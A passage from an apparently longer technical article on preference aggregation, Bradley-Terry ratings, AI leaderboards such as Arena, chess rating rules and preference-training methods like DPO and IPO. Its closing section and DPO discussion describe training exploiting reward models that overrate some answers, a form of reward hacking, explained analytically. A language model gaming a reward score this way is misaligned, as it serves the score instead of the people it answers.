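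In practice, developers set such a limit. Nash learning keeps its guarantee under this limit, but the distortion of standard RLHF can grow exponentially with β, and is unbounded for some ways of choosing which pairs users compare. The same results apply to DPO. Gölz and colleagues also point out that a leaderboard that pools votes from different users on different tasks has the weakness of the Borda count.

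These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that real populations come close to them. A method with a better guarantee doesn't always give a better answer. In the example of A, B and C, Nash learning would always choose A, the last choice of 45% of judges.

### Scores for each person

Recommender systems avoid much of this problem because they don't need one ranking for everyone. BPR gives each user a short list of weights, and Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, apply the same idea to reward models. Their model computes several scores for each answer, and each person has weights that combine them:

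person's score = w₁R₁(x, y) + w₂R₂(x, y) + … + wₖRₖ(x, y)

Here R₁, R₂ and so on are the shared scores for answer y to prompt x. The weights are zero or more and add up to 1. The difference between a person's scores for two answers goes into the Bradley-Terry formula as usual. As in BPR, training finds the shared scores and the weights together.

Suppose two shared scores turn out to measure simplicity and scientific precision. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Lee, Sun and Liu, 2024) uses the example prompt "What is a star?" One answer calls a star a glowing ball in the sky, like the Sun, and gets scores of (2, 0). The other describes a sphere of plasma held together by gravity and gets (0, 3).

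| Person | Weights | Simple answer | Technical answer | Chance of preferring the simple answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | (0.9, 0.1) | 1.8 | 0.3 | 82% |
| Physics student | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.4 | 2.4 | 12% |
| Average of the two | (0.55, 0.45) | 1.1 | 1.35 | 44% |

A reward model with the average weights would slightly favour the technical answer for both people. With personal weights, each person gets a suitable answer. For a new person, LoRe keeps the shared scores fixed and estimates only the weights. With two shared scores, it has to estimate only one number, so a few judgements can be enough.

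Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on people whose judgements had not contributed to the shared scores. The next table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ordered correctly for these people.

| Data | Judgements per new person | One reward model for all | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, simulated users with very different tastes | 9 | 86.4 | 93.3 |
| Reddit summaries, 100 pairs per training judge | 50 | 60.0 | 66.2 |
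| Reddit summaries, 150 pairs per training judge | 50 | 64.3 | 66.7 |
| PRISM, conversations with people in 75 countries | about 4 | 61.0 | 71.0 |

The simulated users are an easy test, since each one is a weighted mixture of ten reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes. On the Reddit summaries, 50% more training data cut LoRe's advantage from 6.2 points to 2.4. The judges had labelled about 4,000 pairs each on average, so the gap might shrink further if training used them all. The ten-point gain on PRISM is the most striking result, because it took only four judgements. It is also the most relevant to chatbots, since the judgements come from many people in real conversations.

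Lee and colleagues use known facts about a judge, such as age and education, whereas LoRe learns weights from the judge's choices. Giving each combination of a fact and a text feature its own weight would require 81,920 weights for 20 facts and 4,096 features. They assume instead that a few underlying patterns are enough, and three patterns would need about 12,300 numbers. The method can score answers for someone who has never judged anything. It also helps when the judges differ from the eventual users, as when college students supply the feedback for a chatbot meant for small children. However, two people with the same recorded facts get the same scores, even if their tastes differ.

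### What single pairs cannot reveal

LoRe requires a record of which votes came from the same person, because very different populations can produce identical pooled votes. Suppose half the judges rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In another population, half the judges rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. The first population disagrees about whether A or C is best, and the second about whether B or C is best, but in both, every pair splits evenly, as if the judges had voted at random.

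Raheja and Pochhi report a proof that comparisons of single pairs can't identify the types of judge in a mixed population, and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three answers. Asking one judge to compare all three pairs would give much the same information as a ranking, if the dataset records which judge made each comparison. Even many more anonymous votes on single pairs would not provide that information.

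Even with personal scores, a company that gives every user the same chatbot must decide whose preferences count when they conflict. It also may not want a reward model to learn that a particular user prefers harmful or false answers.

### Voters who became harder to please

A judge's standards can change too. Users often complain that a language model has got worse. Sometimes its developer has changed it, but the users' expectations may have risen instead. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined this using 1,260,967 blind Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs in which both models had fixed versions.

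For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. These votes made up 17.1% of the total over the whole period. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

A change in who was voting can't fully explain this, because the same voters became harsher.

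| Votes compared | Rise in "both are bad", points per month |
|---|---|
| Same pair of models | 1.71 |
| Same pair, 2024 only | 1.91 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Same voter and same pair | 2.30 |
| New voters' first votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The figure for the same voter and pair comes from only 11,642 votes, so its margin of error is about 1.3 points either way. Arena identifies voters by network address, and several people may share an address. Newcomers also arrived with higher standards, probably because many had already used better models elsewhere.

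Harder prompts are another possible cause of the rise. After Chen and colleagues adjusted for the prompt's language, difficulty, length and other factors, it was still 1.57 points a month, and it was 1.30 for easy English prompts. They couldn't compare votes on identical prompts because the public data don't include the text. The rise also remained when they checked for changes in Arena's website and in how companies ran the models.

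Across all of Arena, better models almost exactly offset voters' higher standards. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against one from May 2023, yet the share of "both are bad" votes only rose from 19.4% at the start to 20.6% at the end.

### Why comparisons held up better than ratings

When voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model 66.5% of the time, with no upward or downward trend. The data are consistent with a change of up to about 2 points in either direction over those months, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. In 2023, the stronger model's share at first fell by as much as 9.4 points, though there were few votes then, and later partly recovered.

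A simple account is that a voter rejects both answers if neither reaches some minimum quality. Suppose a voter rates one answer 6 out of 10 and another 4. With a minimum of 5, the voter picks the first answer. If the minimum rises to 7, the voter calls both bad, although they are still 2 points apart. If forced to choose, the voter would still pick the first.

This is a reason to prefer comparisons to absolute ratings when votes come from different years. A developer who combines "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels from 2023 and 2024 is mixing two standards. There is no sign in the 2024 votes that choices between two answers shifted in the same way.

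Leaderboard ratings can still change, depending on how the leaderboard counts votes for neither answer. Suppose the stronger of two models wins two thirds of the decisive votes, and the share of votes that are decisive falls from 70% to 56%, roughly as it did during 2024. If every other vote counts as half a win for each side, the stronger model's lead shrinks from 83 Elo points to 66, even though voters who pick a winner are choosing as before. Leaving out the "both are bad" votes would avoid this.

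Developers can't rely on comparisons alone, because training a reward model on pairs leaves an arbitrary constant in its scores for each prompt. Ratings of single answers are one way to set that constant. Chen and colleagues suggest correcting such ratings with reference models that never change. To test this, they estimated the monthly drift for each of 18 models from pairs that didn't include that model. Subtracting the drift cut the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A fixed set of prompts and answers would be a better reference, since the prompts would also stay the same.

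Whether to remove the drift depends on the purpose of the rating. Someone checking whether a model has changed should remove it, but a company measuring customer satisfaction should keep it, because customers with higher standards really are less satisfied.

### Language models as judges

Many developers now replace human judges with a language model, which is faster and cheaper. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) had eight such judges compare answers from 55 models on Arena and fitted Bradley-Terry ratings to the results. The rankings were close to those from human votes, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.98. But the judges' ratings were too high for strong models and too low for weak ones, with an average error of 45.9 Elo points.

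Kargi and Salinas trace this mainly to the way developers turn a judge's scores into wins. Each judge graded answers from 1 to 10, and a 9 to 8 win counted as much as an 8 to 2 win, although people would split their votes more evenly in the first case. Kargi and Salinas therefore replaced each win with a probability, σ(βs), where s is the difference between the two grades and β comes from human votes on other models. The average error fell to 17.9 points and the rankings hardly changed. They also calculated ranges meant to contain a new model's human rating 90% of the time. With the correction, these ranges were typically 74 to 143 points wide, depending on the judge, so two models with similar ratings could still be in the wrong order.

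Judges agree on individual pairs much less than the rankings suggest. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On English prompts, the model judges it tested scored between 0.08 and 0.17 against Arena's voters. The researchers reached only 0.2 when they judged 200 French and English prompts by hand. People disagree so much that no single judge could match individual votes closely, but much of the disagreement averages out over thousands of votes. In the paper's test on 20 recent models, ratings based on a model judge had an average error of 54 points.

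Changing the judge can shift a model's score by more than a benchmark's reported margin of error. Kargi and Salinas note that on Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 won 79.0% of comparisons with a reference model under one judge and 49.1% under another, which moved it from second place to eighth. Language models also tend to favour their own answers when they act as judges. And a company can update or retire the model behind a judge without notice, so the standard may change between evaluations.

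## Which pairs are compared, and who chooses them

Someone other than the judge usually chooses which items are compared. If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, this choice would affect only how precisely the strengths can be estimated. When the model is wrong, the choice can also change the ranking, because the fit gives more weight to pairs that are compared often.

### The same opinions on a different schedule

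In the earlier example, 55% of judges rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 45% rank them B, C, A. With 100 votes on each pair, the fit put B 92 Elo points ahead of A. If the judges instead vote only 10 times on B against C, and still 100 times on each of the other pairs, A has 55 + 55 = 110 wins, B has 45 + 10 = 55, and C has 45. The best-fitting ratings now put A first at 0, with B at −6 and C at −64, and the expected wins under these ratings match the totals.

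| Answer | Predicted wins | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 × 0.508 + 100 × 0.592 | 110 |
| B | 100 × 0.492 + 10 × 0.583 | 55 |
| C | 100 × 0.408 + 10 × 0.417 | 45 |

A now ranks first, though no judge has changed an opinion. B led because every judge preferred it to C, and there are now far fewer votes on that pair. A and B tie if B is compared with C one eighth as often as the other pairs. With no votes on B against C, A leads by 35 points. More votes on the same schedule would only make the same ratings more precise.

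A leaderboard can correct for an uneven schedule by weighting the votes. LMSYS originally divided each vote by the probability that the site would pick that pair. In the example, each vote on B against C would count ten times, the totals would return to 110, 145 and 45, and B would again lead by 92 points. According to Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however the site chooses its models.

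This is true in a limited sense. The weights recover the ratings that an equal schedule would have produced, but an equal schedule is itself a convention, and here it favours an answer that most judges rank below A. Weighting also increases the effect of chance, since 10 votes on one pair count as much as 100 on another, and it cannot make up for pairs that were never compared.

### Schedules in sport and on leaderboards

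In a round robin, every team plays every other team, so the organizer doesn't choose the pairs. Most national football leagues use this format, with each pair of teams meeting once at home and once away. In larger competitions, only some of the possible pairs can meet. The 32 teams of the National Football League in the United States play 17 games each, and a team meets fewer than half of the others in a season. Many chess tournaments pair players who have the same score so far, and online games usually match players with similar ratings.

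Pairing players by rating does not invalidate a correct model, because the ratings only determine who meets, and the two players' strengths still determine who is likely to win. Deleting some results after seeing them would invalidate it. Chess players also have some control over their opponents, since they choose which tournaments to enter.

Arena picks both models in each comparison. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), a new model had a sampling weight of 5 until it had 3,000 votes and a weight of 1 afterwards, while the ten highest-rated models had a weight of 3. If the site drew both models in proportion to these weights, any two of the top ten met about nine times as often as any two models with a weight of 1. The higher weights settled new models' ratings sooner and gave visitors better answers by showing them the leading models more often.

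The site could retire a model after 3,000 votes if its maker had released two newer ones in the same series, or if several companies offered better models at the same price or less. By April 2026, public models typically had an equal chance of appearing, except that new and leading models had a higher chance, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). The current policy still allows adjustments but no longer specifies which models benefit.

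### Close matches and thin links

Measuring the gap between two items to a given precision takes the fewest comparisons when they are closely matched. If the better item wins with probability p, the standard error of the estimated gap after n direct comparisons is about 173.7/√(np(1 − p)) Elo points.

| True gap | Better item wins | Standard error after 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 35 |
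| 200 | 76% | 41 |
| 400 | 91% | 60 |
| 800 | 99% | 175 |

LMSYS therefore concentrated votes on models of similar strength. It also designed a rule that favours whichever pair's confidence interval would shrink most with one more vote. In a simulation based on 213,576 real votes, random pairing needed 54% more votes than this rule to estimate the win rates of individual pairs to a given precision, but only 5% more to estimate the ratings. The advantage can disappear when models are hard to tell apart. In a test on votes between five leading models, *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) found that choosing pairs adaptively worked about as well as choosing them uniformly over 300 rounds, and that neither method predicted preferences much better than guessing.

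If a schedule contains only close matches, items far apart in strength are linked only through chains of intermediate items, and errors accumulate along each chain. Suppose two items are 800 points apart and the budget allows 100 comparisons. Comparing them directly estimates the gap with a standard error of 175 points. Dividing the comparisons equally along a chain with one item halfway between them reduces the standard error to 121 points, but a chain with seven evenly spaced items between them raises it to 290.

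Errors are larger when few comparisons link two groups. For example, the members of two chess federations might have played thousands of games within their own federation but only 25 against the other, all between evenly matched players. The ratings within each federation may be very precise, but the estimated difference between the two groups would have a standard error of 69 points. If that estimate is wrong, every player in one federation is rated too high or too low by the same amount relative to the other, and more games within each federation won't reveal the error. Pukdee and colleagues likewise say that the number of comparisons needed for learning depends on how the items are connected and on the margins between them.

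### Sampling and retirement on Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) used 2 million comparisons of 243 models to examine how Arena made these choices. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They found that a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in as many as 34% of a day's comparisons. The highest share for a single model was 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3% for the startup Reka. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%.

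Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them. It also objected to the paper's figure of 8.8% for the share of open models, which it put at 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about definitions, since the lower figure excludes models such as Llama, whose weights are public but which aren't fully open-source. Singh and colleagues estimate 29.7% for those models and 8.9% for fully open-source ones, for a total of 38.6%.

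Appearing in comparisons more often makes a model's rating more precise but doesn't by itself raise it. Retiring models can damage the ratings more. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although only 47 were officially listed as retired. The 205 included 80% of proprietary models, 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source models.

A retired model keeps its rating, but that rating reflects the prompts used before it was retired. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. The first 1,000 comparisons were mostly of the first kind and the next 1,000 mostly of the second. Retiring D halfway through moved B and C up the ranking and A and D down. B rose because it kept its early wins over D and was not compared with D in the second half,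 when most tasks were of the kind D was better at.

Arena's prompts have changed too. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Since May 2026, the comparisons Arena makes from ordinary chats have added longer and harder prompts. Models retired before then will never be compared on these prompts, and reweighting old votes cannot replace the missing results.

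Retiring models also leaves fewer comparisons that connect old models to new ones. Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 comparisons among seven models, with results that followed the Bradley-Terry formula. When every model could be compared with every other, the fit recovered the true order. When each was compared with only some of the others, the fit misplaced four of the seven. Singh and colleagues say only that Arena's own data might be split.

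### The best of several noisy ratings

The most contentious finding was that a company could privately test several unreleased versions of a model under code names, see their ratings, and release only the version it preferred. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such versions from Meta in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March. They found none from academic laboratories. The counts are approximate because the researchers identified each version's maker by asking the model.

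Publishing only the highest of several ratings inflates the score even if the versions are identical. Suppose two copies have a true rating of 1,200, and each measured rating is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 too low. At least one rating is too high in three cases out of four, so the higher rating averages 1,205. With more copies, it becomes more likely that at least one is rated too high. The next table assumes normally distributed errors with a standard error of 10 points.

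| Identical versions tested | Average inflation of the highest rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 27 | 20 |
| 50 | 22 |

Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model on Arena twice. One copy was rated 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That is correct, but a company can still gain from noise by entering a model twice and keeping the higher score.

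Real versions also differ in strength, so part of the gain is genuine. Suppose ten versions have true ratings with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each measurement has a standard error of 10. The highest measured rating will be about 34 points above the average version. About 27 of those points come from choosing a better version and 7 from luck. Arena made the same distinction when it argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But a company that can test only one version doesn't get that help. The version chosen from several is also better only by the standards of Arena's voters.

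Testing several versions of a model and publishing the best one inflates Arena ratings by much less than some of the published estimates. Singh and colleagues report two gains for their simulation, about 100 points from testing 10 versions and, elsewhere in the paper, about 50 points from testing 20. Arena replied that these figures depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions vary, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is plausible, since a rating based on 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 6 points, which would inflate the best of 50 identical versions by about 14.

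Votes cast after a version has been chosen don't have this bias. If the site keeps the earlier votes, an equal number of new ones halves the inflation. If it discards the earlier votes, the inflation disappears. In May 2025, LMArena said that if a model's maker had tested more than ten versions in parallel, the site would mark the model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. Since September 2025, Arena has marked every model that it first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until the model has enough new votes.

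Arena also introduced a public list of retired models. Two of the main recommendations from Singh and colleagues were to publish the score of every version tested and to limit the number tested at a time, such as to three, but Arena adopted neither. Under its current policy, companies can test several versions, and Arena shares the results with them privately. In its May 2025 policy, Arena promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from that July, but the current policy mentions only a fraction of the site's data.

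### Two votes for first place

Even without selective publication, a handful of votes can determine which language model ranks first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Because trying every possible set would take far too long, they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two language models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the Bradley-Terry model to check that the order had changed. Unexpected results have the most influence. The method can miss a smaller set, so the true minimum may be lower.

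| Data | Removed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human judges | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, language model as judge | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Professional men's tennis | 6 | 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

In two votes on Chatbot Arena, one version of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those votes moved it from second place to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4. If it had 5,000 votes, removing two such losses would raise its rating by only about a third of a point, so the two versions must have had nearly the same rating.

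Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more robust because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. But they also found that robustness depends on the gap between the ratings, and MT-bench's leader may have been further ahead. For a lead of a given number of standard errors, the share of results that must be removed to overturn it shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the total number of results. Part of the difference between tennis and Arena therefore comes from the small number of tennis matches in this sample.

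Removing votes at random had much less effect. When Huang and colleagues dropped 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials, and in the other datasets it never changed. Researchers have shown that people can manipulate public leaderboards by planting votes, but the worst case Huang and colleagues found doesn't mean anyone tampered with these votes.

### Reading a small lead

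A model with a 2-point lead has a 50.3% chance of winning a vote. Even if the two models were compared directly, the 95% confidence interval for a measured lead of that size would exclude zero only after about 116,000 votes. A 7-point lead would take about 9,500.

Leads at the top of current leaderboards are often this small. On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) listed 427 models and 9.2 million votes. The table shows some of the leading models, and its last column gives the share of votes the leader should win against each.

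| Rank | Model | Rating | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 | 51.0% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1,512 | 52.2% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 | 52.9% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,501 | 53.7% |
| 15 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 1,493 | 54.9% |

In its software and IT category, Arena (2026) had the same leader 1 point ahead of second place. A model with 10,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a 95% interval of about ±7 points, and one with 3,000 votes has an interval of about ±12. With so few votes, most neighbouring models in the table could easily swap places.

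To show this uncertainty, Arena reports a range of possible ranks for each model. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole intervals lie above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. The next table shows the ranges for the top five models in an example that LMArena calculated from votes released in July 2025. These ranges come from applying the rule to the ten highest-rated models.

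| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Possible ranks among the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,124 | 1,118 to 1,131 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview | 1,098 | 1,082 to 1,114 | 2 to 6 |
| Grok 4 | 1,093 | 1,078 to 1,108 | 2 to 8 |
| o3 | 1,079 | 1,073 to 1,086 | 2 to 9 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 1,078 | 1,071 to 1,085 | 2 to 9 |

First place was clear, but the order of the other models wasn't. The rule is cautious, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the models is larger than chance would explain. If both intervals extend 7 points either way, they stop overlapping at a gap of 14 points, but a gap of 10 is significant at the 5% level if the errors are independent.

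The intervals reflect only random variation in which votes came in. They don't account for a schedule that favours one model, a score chosen from many private tests, or a change in the prompts. More votes narrow the intervals but don't correct these errors.

### Pairs written by the model in training

For a reward model, the language model in training usually determines which pairs the judges see, because it writes both answers. If a certain kind of answer makes up 1% of its output, about 2% of pairs will contain one. Two different kinds that each make up 1% will appear together in one pair out of 5,000. A dataset of 10,000 pairs would contain about two such pairs, too few to show which kind judges prefer.

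Training then changes how often each kind appears. Suppose the reward model overrates one of the rare kinds, and training raises its share of the answers from 1% to 30%. That kind appeared in only about 200 of the 10,000 judged pairs. When the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, fitting it also gives more weight to accuracy on the pairs that were common before training, which may be rare afterwards.

Researchers who compare only answers from one language model also can't measure the effect of a quality that all those answers share. If every answer sounds equally overconfident, the tone cancels out of every comparison, just as a feature of the prompt does, so judges who dislike it can't vote against it. Nor can researchers use the votes to measure how much better an answer would be if it contained something the model never writes.

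Developers can fill some of these gaps by adding answers written by people or by other language models. But if the added answers nearly always win, the reward model may learn to score answers by their source rather than their quality. Developers can also collect new judgements as training changes the language model's answers, so that judges see the kinds of answer the reward model now has to score.

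## Large rating gaps and training for a high score

The Bradley-Terry formula determines how quickly an underdog's chances shrink as the rating gap grows, but there is little evidence to test it when the gap is largest. Organizers seldom pair a grandmaster with a beginner, and when they do, the grandmaster nearly always wins, so each game reveals little about the size of the gap. Errors at large gaps rarely affect ordinary chess players, but they matter a great deal when developers train a language model to score as high as it can.

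### Grandmasters against amateurs

In 2024 FIDE restored a rule that counts any rating gap above 400 points as 400. This capped the favourite's expected score at 92%, so a grandmaster with K = 10 gained at least 0.8 rating points from every win, however weak the opponent.

In September 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, entered the state championships of Louisiana and Iowa. According to *October 2025 FIDE Ratings* (2025), he won all 11 rated games there, against opponents rated no higher than 2250, and gained nine points. This raised his rating to 2816, matching his personal best from ten years earlier. He reportedly played these events to complete the 40 games required for a place in the Candidates Tournament, which selects the challenger for the world title, rather than to gain points.

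FIDE removed the limit from 1 October for players rated 2650 and above, about 70 grandmasters. Its chief executive, Emil Sutovsky, confirmed that Nakamura had triggered the change, but added that at least five other top players had regularly faced strings of very low-rated opponents in 2024 and 2025, a practice known as "farming". According to *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025), players rated 2650 and above now gain 0.1 points from a win when FIDE's table gives an expected score of 99%. They gain nothing when the gap is more than 735 points, because the table then gives 100%.

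Neither rule matches the results that Jeff Sonas gave Friedel (2025) for *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*. Between January 2022 and April 2023, players rated 2600 to 2799 played 199 games against opponents rated below 2000 and scored 192 points, or 96.5%. They played about 13 of these games a month, with a typical score of 12.5 out of 13. The table shows how a player's rating would change over 13 such games with K = 10 if every gap were more than 735 points.

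| Largest gap counted | Expected score per game | Change after scoring 12.5 | Change after winning all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 points | 92% | +5.4 | +10.4 |
| 500 points | 96% | +0.2 | +5.2 |
| 600 points | 98% | −2.4 | +2.6 |
| No limit | 100% | −5.0 | 0 |

A typical result used to raise a top player's rating by about 5 points and now lowers it by 5. Sonas suggested that a limit of 500 or 600 points would probably fit the results better and would still let the grandmaster gain points by winning.

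Part of the problem is FIDE's table, which follows the normal curve and rounds to whole percentages. For a gap of 750 points, the Bradley-Terry formula gives 98.7% instead of 100%, and a player with the typical score would lose 3.3 rating points. It is unclear from the 199 games whether the Bradley-Terry curve is also too steep. It would have predicted a total score of 193 if every gap had been 600 points, which is almost exactly the actual total, and 197 if every gap had been 800. The games also took place before FIDE's March 2024 correction, which raised every rating below 2000, so many of the amateurs were probably stronger than their ratings implied.

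Sonas's main worry was the sudden change at 2650. With the same results, a player rated 2649 gains about 5 points and a player rated 2650 loses about 5. The weaker player's rating still follows the old rule, so an amateur with K = 20 who loses to a top grandmaster can lose 1.6 points while the grandmaster gains none. The grandmaster David Howell objected that the new rule would drive away players who make a living from open tournaments. He proposed a narrower rule, under which only players whose opponents had a high enough average rating could qualify for the Candidates.

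### Judges who answer at random

Judges sometimes click the wrong button even when one answer is clearly worse. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, allowed for this in one of the early systems that learned from human comparisons. They trained software to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking people which of two short video clips showed better behaviour. They fitted scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, but assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random. If ε is the share of random answers, then

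P(A wins) = (1 − ε)σ(s − t) + ε/2

With ε = 0.1, the favourite's chance levels off at 95% as the rating gap grows. FIDE's 400-point rule also caps the expected score, but it doesn't change the score for smaller gaps, whereas this formula flattens the whole curve slightly.

The change affects surprising votes most. Suppose a judge picks the answer that a reward model scored lower. The table gives the loss from that vote and the strength of the correction, which is how hard the vote pushes the two scores in the judge's direction. Without random answers, the correction is 1 − p, as in the example about boiling an egg.

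| Lead of the rejected answer, Elo points | Loss, no random answers | Correction | Loss, 10% random answers | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 400 | 2.40 | 0.91 | 2.03 | 0.56 |
| 800 | 4.62 | 0.99 | 2.83 | 0.15 |
| 1,200 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 2.98 | 0.02 |

The plain formula gives the most surprising votes the most influence, so a few careless clicks can distort the scores. With the adjusted formula, the correction is strongest at a gap of about 255 points and fades at larger gaps, where a slip is the more likely explanation. But surprising votes that are right then have almost no effect either, even though they are the evidence most needed to correct a model that badly overrates some kind of answer.

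The choice of ε also changes large gaps. When an answer wins 90% of its votes, the plain formula puts it 382 points ahead, and the adjusted one puts it 492 ahead. At 95%, the plain formula gives a lead of 511 points, while the adjusted one gives an infinite lead, because random votes account for all the votes against the answer. Setting ε too high therefore exaggerates large differences. Christiano and colleagues tested several parts of their method by removing them one at a time, but did not test the 10% figure this way. A developer could estimate the rate of random votes by mixing in pairs where one answer is obviously worse.

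### When every judge agrees

If every vote goes to the same answer, the fitted gap grows without limit even when ε is zero, for the same reason that an unbeaten chess player has an infinite rating. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) based their main criticism of DPO on this in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. DPO's parameter β is supposed to keep the trained model close to the original one. For two answers A and B, the optimal model's odds of giving A rather than B are the original odds multiplied by exp(gap/β). If the gap is infinite, the optimal model never gives B, whatever the value of β.

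Unanimous votes are common even when people disagree. If 80% of judges prefer A, three votes will all go to A about half the time. Most pairs receive only one vote, which is always unanimous, so the votes make judges seem to agree far more than they do.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which aims for a high probability of winning instead of high log-odds. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so the gap stays finite. For a chosen answer c and a rejected answer d, the IPO loss is proportional to

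(ln[π(c|x)/π₀(c|x)] − ln[π(d|x)/π₀(d|x)] − 1/(2β))²

π₀ is the original model and π is the trained one. The loss is zero when training has multiplied the ratio of c's probability to d's by exp(1/(2β)), which is about 148 when β = 0.1. The loss rises again if training increases the ratio further.

The next table shows how often the optimal model would give answer A when only two answers are possible and the original model gave each half the time.

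| β | DPO, 80% of votes for A | DPO, all votes for A | IPO, 80% of votes for A | IPO, all votes for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | 100% | 95% | 99% |
| 1 | 80% | 100% | 57% | 62% |
| 5 | 57% | 100% | 51% | 52% |

With IPO, a large β keeps the model near its starting point even when the votes are unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also object that log-odds overweight small improvements near certainty. Raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to the score as raising it from 50% to 91%. Such a small improvement is also hard to detect from votes. If judges voted at random 10% of the time, answers with true win rates of 99% and 99.9% would win 94.1% and 94.9% of their votes.

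The problem may be less severe in practice than in theory. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues explain that a separate reward model is less vulnerable because developers regularize it and stop training before the gaps become extreme. Its scores therefore stay moderate, and the penalty for moving away from the original model still works. Stopping early can also protect DPO. In addition, a language model can't adjust each answer's probability independently, because all its answers depend on the same parameters. The experiments behind IPO used only three or four possible answers and no language model. In one, A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, once each, and DPO raised A's probability to one for every β tested. In another, an answer that had never won ended up with a probability of zero.

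IPO can also put a majority winner in second place. It rewards an answer's average win rate against the answers in the data, so when every pair is equally common, it ranks answers by total wins, as the Bradley-Terry fit does. The ranking can change if judges compare new answers that the model writes during training. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) reports that minimizing the IPO loss on such data is equivalent to finding the Nash learning solution.

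Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, call this weakness in DPO a well-known issue and propose a cautious remedy. They split the judged pairs into parts, train a model on each part, and combine the models by a worst-case rule that favours answers on which they agree. An answer that one model scores highly because of a few lucky votes then gets little credit. Their proof covers a simplified setting in which each answer has its own probability. In that setting, their guarantee requires data that cover the answers of only one good model, while DPO's requires data that cover the answers of every model that training could produce.

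### A score that becomes a target

A sports rating measures how well a player has done, and most players raise it by playing better. Farming can raise it without any improvement. Under the 400-point rule, a grandmaster who scored 96.5% against amateurs gained an average of 0.45 points per game this way. A player who cared only about rating would look for the opponents against whom the formula most underestimated the player's score.

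Training a language model on a reward model's scores constantly involves this kind of search. The language model writes many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, including any that the reward model has overrated. A company that publishes only the highest of a few dozen leaderboard ratings also benefits from errors, but training can select from millions of answers.

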